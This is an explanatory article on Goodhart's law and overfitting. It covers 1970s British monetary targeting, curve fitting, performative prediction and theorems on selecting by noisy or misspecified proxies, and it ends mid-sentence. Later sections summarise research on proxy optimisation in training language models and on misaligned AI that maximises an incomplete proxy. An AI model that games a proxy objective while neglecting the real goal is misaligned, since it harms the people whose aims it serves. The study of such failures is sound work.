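# Goodhart's law and overfitting: proxy optimisation in markets, companies and machine learning

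## What are Goodhart's law and overfitting?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once someone uses it as a target. It comes from economics and is named after Charles Goodhart, who made the remark in 1975 while advising the Bank of England on monetary policy. Overfitting is a term from statistics and machine learning. A model overfits when it matches the data used to build it so closely that it predicts new data badly.

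School exams are a simple example of Goodhart's law. Marks are a fair guide to what pupils have learned when little depends on them. Once a school's reputation depends on them, teachers may start "teaching to the test", and marks can then rise without a matching improvement in education. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens its survey of such failures with this example.

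### From a remark about money to a general law

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. They targeted the quantity of money because in past data it had moved with total national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. In a short first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country naturally picked the measure of money that had shown the most stable relation to incomes up to that date. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 made some deterioration likely, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

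He had watched the British case from the inside. Until 1971 the authorities held credit down with direct ceilings on bank lending, while the large clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they charged and paid. In May 1971 the Bank of England published Competition and Credit Control, a plan to abolish the ceilings and the cartel and to influence credit through interest rates and market operations.

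The Bank's economists tried to predict what would happen if the ceilings were removed. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett had already studied the demand for money in *The importance of money*, a 1970 research paper. Goodhart (2014) recounts in *Competition and Credit Control* that they had found no statistically significant effect of the ceilings on M3, a broad measure of money that includes cash, current accounts and savings deposits. The Bank suggested to the Treasury that if imposing the ceilings had not changed M3, removing them should not change it much either.

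That inference failed badly. In the first half of the 1973/74 banking year, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent, and the official forecast had missed more than a quarter of the increase. Goodhart attributes the error to a variable the equations left out, the gap between lending and deposit rates. The cartel had pegged both rates, so the gap was constant throughout the data, and a regression cannot estimate the effect of a variable that never changes. After the reform, banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates and keeping lending rates low, so the gap narrowed and at times in 1972 and 1973 turned negative.

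When the gap is negative, a company can profit by borrowing money and depositing it in a bank. If it borrows at 10 per cent and deposits at 11, it earns £10,000 a year on every £1 million. Bank lending and M3 each rise by £1 million, although nobody has bought or produced anything. Officials called this the merry-go-round. The Bank made it worse when it used one of its own instruments, calls for "special deposits". These calls were meant to leave the banks short of funds, but they also pushed the gap down further.

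Goodhart still thinks much of the growth in M3 was artificial and mattered little to the real economy, but he does not excuse monetary policy altogether. There was an unsustainable boom, interest rates were below the rate of inflation by the end of 1973, and inflation later peaked at over 25 per cent. He leaves open how much of that inflation came from money and how much from oil prices and wage indexation.

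The episode is less clear evidence for a general law than its fame suggests. The authorities had rewritten the rules of banking, the government had begun a "dash for growth", and then the oil shock arrived. Any of these could have disturbed the old relation even if nobody had been targeting M3. M1, a narrower measure consisting mainly of cash and current accounts, stayed close to what earlier equations had predicted. Goodhart's law could explain this, since M3 was the official index and M1 was not. The banking reform could also explain it about equally well, because M1 contained few of the interest-bearing deposits for which the banks were competing. Goodhart had recommended in February 1971 that the Bank concentrate on M1 because he expected the reform to distort M3. The suggestion was much weaker in the paper that went to the Treasury.

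Goodhart presented the British experience at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the papers the following year, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the law's first appearance. The reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), describes the attempt to run the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The law, as he worded it, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put it under pressure "for control purposes".

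In *Goodhart's law*, he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas backed with a worked-out theory. Lucas reasoned that people adapt to whatever policy is in force, so relations estimated under an old policy may not hold under a new one. Goodhart sees the same basic idea in his own remark, but adds that officials who have announced a target also want to be seen to hit it. They may change their own conduct, or look away when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the figures.

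The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. She was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997). Hoskin (1996) had already given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*. Strathern also argued, in a passage reproduced in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, that the more people come to expect good examination results, the less well the results distinguish one candidate from another.

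Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities, such as money and income, that fails when a policymaker relies on it, whereas Strathern was describing a single measure and did not say what it is supposed to track. That makes her version easier to apply to schools, hospitals or software, but harder to test, because a measure can only be good or bad as a measure of something. She also dropped the cautious "will tend to". Goodhart's phrasing seems safer here, since John and colleagues note that such failure is often only partial. Neither author claimed that aiming at a measure must make the underlying outcome worse. A measure can lose its value as information while the outcome stays the same or even improves.

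Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably has scholarly precedence over Goodhart's.

### Overfitting

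No banks, pupils or officials are necessary for overfitting. It can happen to one person with a ruler and a handful of readings.

A statistical model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To fit the model, the modeller looks for the parameters that bring its predictions as close as possible to a set of examples, called the training data. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the predictions are, and it is larger when they are worse. A common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. A loss of zero means every prediction is exactly right.

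The modeller already knows the readings in the training data, so the model is useful only if it predicts readings that nobody has taken yet. A low loss on the training data doesn't show that it can. To find out, the modeller tries the model on test data, which are examples that were not used to fit it.

An experimenter hangs weights from a spring and reads the position of an attached pointer on a scale. The pointer stands at 1 centimetre with no weight, and each added weight moves it down by 2 centimetres, so the true positions for zero to four weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The experimenter does not know this and reads the scale carelessly, with errors of up to a centimetre, writing down 2, 2, 6, 7 and 8. These five readings are the training data. Later the experimenter repeats the measurements with the same weights and gets 2, 4, 4, 8 and 8, which are the test data.

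Next, we fit polynomials of increasing degree to the first set. A polynomial of degree 0 is a flat line, one of degree 1 is a sloping line, and each further degree allows one more bend. The losses are as follows.

| Curve fitted to the first readings | Parameters | Loss on the training data | Loss on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line (degree 0) | 1 | 6.40 | 5.80 |
| Straight line (degree 1) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
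| Degree 2 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Degree 3 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Degree 4 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.80 |

The training loss falls at every step and ends at zero, because a degree-4 polynomial can pass through any five such points. The test loss drops steeply, stays flat for a while, and then more than doubles. The degree-4 curve predicts that the pointer would stand at 22 centimetres with five weights. The true answer is 11, and the fitted straight line predicts 10.1.

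At first, making the curve more flexible lets it follow the real pattern, which is present in both sets of readings. Moving from the flat line to the sloping one captures the fact that weights stretch the spring, so both losses fall. Once the curve follows the pattern, it can fit the training data better only by bending towards the careless errors in those readings, and the next set of readings has different errors.

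The size of this effect can be calculated exactly in simple cases. Suppose the model can represent the true law, the errors in the readings are independent with variance σ², and the modeller fits p parameters to n readings by minimising the mean squared error. Then the expected training loss is σ²(1 − p/n), and the expected test loss, measured on new readings at the same points, is σ²(1 + p/n). Each unnecessary parameter lowers the training loss by σ²/n on average and raises the test loss by the same amount. When p equals n, as with the degree-4 curve, the training loss is zero and the expected test loss is 2σ².

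The gap between the two losses is 2pσ²/n, so it shrinks as the number of readings grows. With 500 readings instead of five, the expected gap for the degree-4 curve would be a hundredth as large. This kind of divergence is sampling error. It arises because the sample is finite and noisy, and more data of the same kind would reduce it.

The test data are also a sample, and five readings give only a rough estimate of a model's error. The true law of the spring would score 1.00 on the second set, worse than the fitted line's 0.70, only because of how the errors in those readings happened to fall. A modeller who picks the straight line because it has the lowest figure in the right-hand column has also used the second set to make a choice, so 0.70 is no longer an unbiased estimate of how that line will do in future. Practitioners therefore usually divide their data into three parts. They set the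 parameters with the training data, choose between models with the validation data, and use the test data only once, for a final check.

The same curve often appears over time when a modeller trains a single flexible model, such as a neural network, by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. The training loss keeps falling, while the validation loss falls and then rises. Early stopping means ending training at about the point where the validation loss stops improving. Regularisation is any penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, such as a term added to the loss that penalises large parameter values. The curve is common but not universal, since some models with far more parameters than data points fit their training data exactly and still predict well.

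### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

We can describe both ideas with the same three terms, whether or not overfitting turns out to be a case of Goodhart's law. The goal is the outcome someone wants, which is usually hard to measure. The proxy is the measurable quantity they reward or optimise instead. Optimisation pressure is how strongly they optimise or reward the proxy: how many candidates they search, how long they train, or how large a reward they attach to it. Manheim and Garrabrant use "goal" and "proxy" in much the same sense, and define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the two, caused by optimisation.

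For central banks in the 1970s, the goal was low inflation, the proxy was the chosen measure of money, and the pressure was their effort to control that measure. For a modeller fitting a curve, the goal is a low loss on future readings and the proxy is the loss on the training data. The pressure grows with each additional polynomial degree the modeller tries.

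## Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about how to limit overfitting. If overfitting and teaching to the test are the same kind of failure, these methods may also work on schools and companies. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made a similar argument in a 2022 essay. His six remedies are to choose a proxy closer to the goal, add regularisation, inject noise, stop early, restrict the capacity of the model or organisation, or increase its capacity so far that it can do well on the proxy without doing worse on the goal.

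### The case for yes

Sohl-Dickstein's example is a program that labels photographs. A researcher wants to show that it labels a standard set of test images correctly, but training it on those images would be cheating, so the researcher trains it on a proxy dataset of other images. Accuracy is also hard to optimise directly. It only counts right and wrong answers, so a tiny change to the parameters usually leaves it the same and gives no indication of how to improve them. The researcher therefore minimises a proxy objective, a smoother loss that also depends on how much probability the model gave to the right label.

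Substituting a dataset for future images and a smooth loss for accuracy can both lead the model away from the goal, but only the first substitution is related to overfitting in the statistical sense. More training images would make the dataset a better stand-in for future images, but the smooth loss would still differ from accuracy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put the same case in mathematical terms and say that overfitting "can be regarded as an instance" of the law. Let ω be one candidate, such as one setting of a model's parameters. The goal G(ω) is the model's average performance on all the data it could be given, and the proxy M(ω) is its average performance on the training sample. Across a varied set of candidates, M and G usually rise together. Optimisation keeps only the candidates with the highest M, and M is no longer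 a good measure if it doesn't correlate with G among them.

The curves fitted to the spring in the previous section behave this way. Across all five, a low training loss is a useful sign because it rules out the flat line. But among the four that fit the training data best, it is a bad sign, because the curve with the lowest training loss does worst on the test data and the one with the highest does best.

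El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that their paper falls short of explaining overfitting. Most of their results assume that the discrepancy between M and G is independent of G, but in curve fitting the discrepancy and G are plainly connected. When a curve bends towards the errors in its training data, it raises M and lowers G at the same time.

### The case for no

In the standard examples of Goodhart's law, people change their behaviour in response to a rule or measure. British banks competed for deposits once the Bank of England changed the rules, and teachers drill their pupils once marks decide a school's reputation. A spring, however, stretches by the same amount whichever curve the experimenter fits to it, so a modeller can set some readings aside and trust them later as a test of the curve. A manager who sets aside a performance measure cannot trust it in the same way, because employees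 may find out about it, so the cures for overfitting may not work in management.

This objection shows that Goodhart's law covers more than overfitting, but it excludes overfitting only if the law requires a reaction. Goodhart's own wording gives some support to excluding it, since he refers to pressure "for control purposes" and the experimenter is trying to predict the spring, not control it. The definition Manheim and Garrabrant use does not require a reaction, and overfitting meets it.

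Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a separate objection. He notes that overfitting refers to a gap between performance on the proxy and performance on the goal, not to an absolute decline in performance on the goal, for which he proposed the name "strong version of Goodhart's law". The gap can easily grow while performance on the goal improves. Suppose a model makes errors on 5 per cent of its training images and 8 per cent of new ones, and further training lowers these figures to 1 and 6 per cent. The gap has grown from three points to five, even though the model now makes fewer errors on new images.

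So overfitting is not the same as the strong law, whose conditions are a separate question. It could still be a case of the ordinary law, because neither Goodhart nor Strathern said that performance on the goal must get worse.

### Four mechanisms

The disagreement is easier to settle if we ask why the proxy diverges from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

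Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for a lucky error. Take a university that admits the applicants with the highest marks in one exam, and suppose that marks are the sum of ability and luck, both normally distributed. The expected ability of an applicant who scores m marks above average is then

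m × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(luck))

above average. If ability and luck vary equally, applicants who score 20 marks above average are on average only 10 above it in ability. The university still does better than if it had drawn names from a hat, but its new students will disappoint anyone who took their marks at face value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

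Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so a relation between measured wind speed and storm damage that holds on ordinary days will fail in a hurricane. In machine learning, the paper links this variant to *under*fitting. A modeller may choose a simple curve because the more complicated terms are too small to notice in the available data, then use it to pick options for which those terms are large. An overfitted curve can fail in a similar way. The degree-4 curve for the spring did so only one weight beyond the data.

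In causal Goodhart, someone who acts on a measure changes the system being measured. A company that puts up windmills where past wind speeds were highest may put up so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the company understood the wind well beforehand, because the old measurements were taken when there were no windmills.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. The paper's example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras, though the paper does not treat the story as certain. John and colleagues describe a similar scheme in Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid one cent for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. People then began to notice live rats without tails in the city, and some residents were farming rats for the reward.

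Three causes matter most when choosing a remedy: sampling error, a misspecified proxy and behavioural response. The four mechanisms do not correspond neatly to them. Luck in an exam is sampling error if it averages out when the same pupils sit more exams. If the examiners reward neat handwriting, the proxy is misspecified, and more exams will not correct it. Extremal failures usually involve a misspecified proxy, although too few observations can also produce them. The windmill company's proxy is also misspecified, because it leaves out the effect of the windmills, which more readings from empty fields will not show. Cobra breeding and rat farming are behavioural responses.

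John and colleagues offer a simpler division. They call regressional and extremal failures "inferential", because the optimiser only chooses among options whose properties are already fixed. Causal and adversarial failures are problems of "control", because someone's action changes the world that the proxy was measuring. Overfitting is an inferential failure caused by sampling error. It is mainly regressional, since a modeller who selects parameters for a low training loss also selects them for agreement with the errors in the training data. The problem with monetary targeting in the 1970s was one of control. Both are cases of Goodhart's law in the broad sense, but a remedy for one won't necessarily work for the other.

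### One credit score, three faults

An imaginary lender wants to lend to people who will repay in full. It cannot know in advance who will, so it ranks applicants by a score based on its records of past loans.

Suppose first that 10 per cent of borrowers default in each of 20 postcodes, so knowing a borrower's postcode doesn't help predict default, and that the lender has records of 100 loans from each. By chance, the recorded default rates will scatter around 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 will on average be just under 5 per cent. A score that favours this postcode will be useless on new loans, despite looking excellent on the old ones. This is sampling error, and more data of the same kind fixes it. With 10,000 loans from each postcode, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points and the lowest recorded rate is on average about 9.4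 per cent.

The loans run for five years, and the lender doesn't want to wait that long to learn from them, so it counts a loan as good if the borrower misses no payment in the first year. Some of its loans have low payments in the first year and much higher ones afterwards. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who take these loans miss a payment in the first year and 18 per cent eventually default, while for loans with level payments the figures are 4 and 10 per cent. The riskier loans will therefore score better. A million extra first-year records would only make the lender more certain of the 2 and 4 per cent figures. The proxy is misspecified, so the lender needs data on what happened over the full five years.

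Now suppose the lender has fixed both problems. Half of its past applicants owed little on their credit cards, and 5 per cent of them defaulted. The other half owed a lot, and 15 per cent of them defaulted. The lender begins to offer cheaper loans to people with low card balances. Some applicants with high balances learn of this and, shortly before they apply, move the debt somewhere the lender doesn't look. They are no more able to repay as a result. If 60 per cent of them do this, then out of every 100 applicants the low-balance group contains 50 who always had low balances and 30 who have disguised their debts. The group's default rate rises from 5 to 8.75 per cent.

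The lender's estimate of 5 per cent was correct for the people it described, and more records from the same period would only confirm it. Applicants who change their behaviour are also not necessarily trying to trick the lender. If they had reacted by paying off their cards out of income, they might have become safer borrowers, and the lender would have gained.

### When predictions change what they predict

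The Lucas critique describes the lender's last problem in general terms. The coefficients an economist estimates depend on the policy in force, so predicting them under a new policy requires a theory of how people make choices as well as data from the old policy.

Machine-learning researchers have a matching idea. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name performative prediction to problems in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise an average loss,

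E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D,

where z is one person's data, ℓ is the loss and D is the distribution of data in the population. In the performative version, D becomes D(θ), the distribution that results when people know or feel the effects of the model with parameters θ. The parameters now appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the population.

Each of the three causes corresponds to a different part of this notation. Sampling error arises because the modeller has only a finite sample from D. A proxy is misspecified if ℓ, or the information recorded in z, leaves out part of the goal. A behavioural response is a difference between D and D(θ). A larger sample from D reduces sampling error but not the difference between D and D(θ).

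The lender could collect new data and refit its score after each change. Suppose the discount for a low card balance always equals the difference between the two groups' predicted default rates. Suppose also that each percentage point of discount leads 6 per cent of high-balance applicants to disguise their debts, so the original 10-point discount gives the 60 per cent used above. If the lender refits the score every year, the default rates for the low-balance group are as follows.

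| Year | Rate the lender predicts | Rate it then observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 8.75% |
| 2 | 8.75% | 7.73% |
| 3 | 7.73% | 8.04% |
| 4 | 8.04% | 7.95% |

In the second year the lender is too pessimistic. It has cut the discount, so fewer people move their debts, and the group is safer than the previous year's figures suggested. The predictions settle at just under 8 per cent. The score is then accurate again for the population it has produced, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability.

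Fresh data have therefore only partly helped. The score used to separate two groups whose default rates differed by 10 percentage points, and now the difference is about 7. A stable score is also not necessarily the best one for the lender, which might earn more with a smaller discount that fewer people try to exploit. Refitting may never reach a stable score, because a model's predictions can swing back and forth indefinitely if people react strongly enough to small changes in it.

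### Does one mechanism unite the cases?

John and colleagues propose that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, explains similar problems in bureaucracies, markets, machine learning, animal courtship and addiction. In their account, a "regulator" has a goal and rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. Neither has to be a person. Peahens, for example, choose mates by plumage, a proxy for the quality of the offspring. In the brain, dopamine signals are a proxy for the value of an action, and addictive drugs raise the signal without providing the value.

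On their account, pressure towards failure arises when agents face consequences that depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough for the proxy to rise in ways that do not serve the goal. Those ways are often easier, so a search for higher proxy values tends to find them, even when the search is blind. In Hanoi, for example, it was easier to cut off a rat's tail and release the rat than to reduce the number of rats. The pressure does not always lead to failure. A company may go bankrupt if its sales department inflates its figures badly enough, so managers have a reason to step in before that happens.

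Overfitting satisfies both conditions. The fitting procedure keeps whichever parameters lower the training loss, and matching random errors in the data lowers that loss without improving prediction. The account can therefore include overfitting even when there is no adversary, although its authors say they are less interested in inference problems that lead to no action in the world.

A theory this broad may explain little. John and colleagues concede that they do not know what a formal model of their mechanism would look like. They also expect failure to become more likely as systems become more complex, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

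The most damaging criticism came in a commentary published with the article. In *Proxy failures in practice*, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) argue that many proxies fail without any feedback that drives them away from the goal. Of their three examples from academic life, only the use of citations to judge researchers clearly fits the proposed mechanism. Another is the use of profit to judge scientific publishers, which have margins of 20 to 40 per cent but benefit from public subsidy, monopoly rents on copyright, and researchers' unpaid writing and reviewing. Profit was a poor guide to their performance from the start. The last is the use of public appearances to measure whether academics help society. Eugenicists drew huge audiences in the 1920s, so a count of appearances would have rated them highly.

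This criticism seems right, because a theory of how pressure widens the gap between proxy and goal cannot explain a gap that existed before anyone applied pressure. The difference affects how to fix a proxy. If a university stopped rewarding citations, researchers would have less reason to inflate them, and the count might recover some of its value. Publishers' profits would be just as misleading even if investors stopped rewarding them. A misspecified proxy needs to be replaced with a better measure, whether or not anyone is optimising it.

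The psychologist Bruce Burns, another commentator, points out in *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment* (2024) that people constantly use proxies that keep working. For instance, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the habit works about as well after years of use. Burns suggests that such rules of thumb last because nobody involved has a conflicting aim. He argues that rat tails might have been a reasonable measure in Hanoi if the residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did.

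That is plausible for rat tails, but shared aims do not prevent sampling error. Suppose every doctor in a hospital wants only to save lives, and the staff compare 20 equally good rules for treating heart attacks on 100 past cases each. The rule with the best record will still look better than it is.

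## When does optimising a proxy make the goal worse?

The hospital that adopts the rule with the best record will be disappointed, but its patients will be no worse off, because all 20 rules were equally good. In other cases, choosing by a proxy can damage the goal, depending on how the proxy's errors behave at very high scores and on what the optimiser gives up to raise the proxy.

### Choosing by a noisy measure

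Suppose each candidate has a true value G, and the person choosing sees only a proxy M, which equals G plus an error. Suppose also that G and the error are independent and normal, both with mean zero. The previous section used a formula for this case when it discussed exam marks, and the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

The covariance between M and the quantity G − kM is Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(error)), which is zero. When variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so knowing M tells us nothing about G − kM, and its average stays at zero whatever M is. Therefore

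E[G | M = m] = km,

where the left-hand side is the average true value of candidates who score m.

If both variances are 1, then k is one half, which gives the following averages.

| Number of candidates | Average score of the top scorer | Average true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The gap between score and value keeps growing, but the value grows too. Someone who could see G directly would find a candidate with a value of about 3.2 among 1,000, so the noise lowers the value of the chosen candidate by about 0.9.

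*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this kind of disappointment its name. The paper is about analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007) stood by that result in a correction, after finding a mistake in the simulation behind some of their original figures.

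They recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected before measuring. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same candidate in first place. The adjustment can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If G has mean 0 and variance 1, a candidate with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has an expected G of 0.75, while one with a score of 2 and an error variance of one third has an expected G of 1.5.

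### When very large errors are not very rare

The reassuring table above depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa and Thomas (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that if a normal variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least 5 above is less than 1 per cent. An error that follows a power law might instead exceed x with probability 1/x³, for any x from 1 upwards. If this error is at least 4, the chance that it is at least 5 is 51 per cent. Power laws are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−tx) with t greater than zero.

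The tails of the distributions determine whether a very high score is likely to come from G, the error or both. If G and the error are both normal with variance 1, a candidate who scores 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a G of 5 and an error of 5 as a G of 0 and an error of 10. High scorers are therefore usually both good and lucky. If G and the error both follow the power law above, a split of 1 and 9 is about 60 times as likely as 5 and 5, so a high scorer is usually either very good or very lucky. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high score nearly always comes from luck.

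To see how this affects selection, suppose an employer has many applicants, half of them good (G = 1) and half bad (G = 0). It gives them a test whose error is either normal or follows the power law above. For a fair comparison, both errors have mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so the correlation between test score and quality is 0.5 in both cases. The table gives the share of hired applicants who are good.

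| Applicants hired | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Top 50% | 72% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 90% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 97% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 99% | 57% |
| Top one in a million | over 99% | 51% |

Power-law errors are mostly small, so the test with these errors is better for an employer that hires half of its applicants. But an employer that hires only the top 0.1 per cent would do little better with this test than by choosing at random. Nearly everyone who scores that high has had an enormous error, and good applicants are hardly more likely than bad ones to have such an error.

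In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of the results in both columns, as part of a study of a penalty used in training language models. They assume that the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, tends to zero as t grows, as it does for normally distributed errors. Then stricter selection raises the average goal without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.

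In the opposite result, the average goal value among the selected candidates returns to the average for the whole pool as selection gets stricter. This result assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. Roughly, if the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The result also assumes that the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

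El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed several distributions. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, a case on the border between light and heavy tails, the average goal rises and then stays flat however strict the selection becomes. When goal and error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy remains an excellent guide even at the extremes, so heavy tails are not a problem in themselves. For log-normal errors they had no proof, but they cautiously reported computations suggesting that the goal rises, falls and then rises again. The second rise cannot last, because the theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers log-normal errors and implies that the goal eventually returns to its average.

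They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14 per cent. The rule is rough, though. In one of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, it puts the limit at one candidate in 256, but selection becomes counterproductive only at about one in four million.

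### Gains that shrink, gains that vanish, and losses

Authors use the same words for three different outcomes. Gains shrink when the goal keeps rising but by less than the proxy, as with normal errors. Gains vanish when the goal rises and then falls back to its level without selection, as with power-law errors. Selection causes a loss only when the goal ends up below that level.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. This happens in the employer example with power-law errors. Above any cut-off m of at least 2, the bad applicants score 1.5m on average and the good ones score half a point less, because a bad applicant needed a larger error to get in. Kwa and Thomas would call this case "catastrophic", because selection achieves nothing in the limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's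 law*, would call it "weak", because they reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its lowest possible value. Yet using the test leaves nobody in this example worse off, apart from the cost of running it.

Kwa and Thomas note that selection can do worse on average than a random choice only if the error depends on the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, better candidates need less luck to pass any given cut-off, so they are at least as likely to pass as worse ones.

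Such dependence is easy to imagine. Kwa and Thomas, for instance, expect that more complicated plans will often have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. Suppose an investor chooses among projects, half of them worth +1 and half worth −1. The sound projects are simple, and the investor's estimates of them are exactly right. The bad ones are obscure, so estimates of them have normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. If the investor accepts every project with an estimate above 0.5, the accepted projects are worth 0.63 on average, above the pool's average of zero. If the investor accepts only projects with an estimate above 1.5, every accepted project is worth −1, because the sound projects are all estimated at +1 and only bad ones can pass the threshold. This happens even though the errors have light tails and the estimates are right on average for both kinds of project.

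El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimising a proxy can make the goal worse without limit. In their worst case, the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm that changes its users' tastes. The proxy was an estimate of user satisfaction that understated how addictive the recommendations were. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and they chose the parameters of this toy model themselves. But it does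 show that even when a proxy correlates strongly with the goal overall, the version that scores best on the proxy can do badly on the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi looked at dependence more systematically. If goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the average goal above a high cut-off m is approximately

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c).

They conclude that dependence does not change the basic result for normal variables, and that the goal still rises without limit. This relies on their assumption that the goal varies more than the error. If the goal instead has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and the covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average. But this proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so even a casual check would reveal the problem. Jointly normal variables can't produce the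 kind of proxy that is harder to detect, which helps under light optimisation and harms under heavy optimisation.

In their heavy-tailed example, optimising the proxy does make the goal worse. The goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. The stricter the selection, the closer the average goal gets to 0. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so we can't assume that lighter tails are better when the error and the goal are dependent.

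*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from mathematical results of this kind that harm under strong optimisation is plausibly the default, because the favourable cases require narrow conditions, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It therefore calls for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI. The claim about the breaking point has a good deal of support. The employer's two tests had the same correlation with quality, so the correlation could not have shown which test fails at the top. The claim that harm is the default has much less support. The theorems describe what follows from a given distribution of errors, not which distributions are common, and unlimited losses require a rather special relation between error and goal.

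### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies misspecified proxies in a model without noise. The state of the world is a list of features, and the goal increases with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible value. An optimiser maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the features, as far as the resources allow.

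The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy further by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four amounts can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. Optimising the proxy therefore lowers the total if the website started at 16, but raises it if the website started at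 12.

The philosopher Sven Neth makes this dependence on the starting point explicit with a smaller example. In Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, someone cares about x + y, say happiness plus beauty, but can measure only x. Neither can be negative, and the resource limit is

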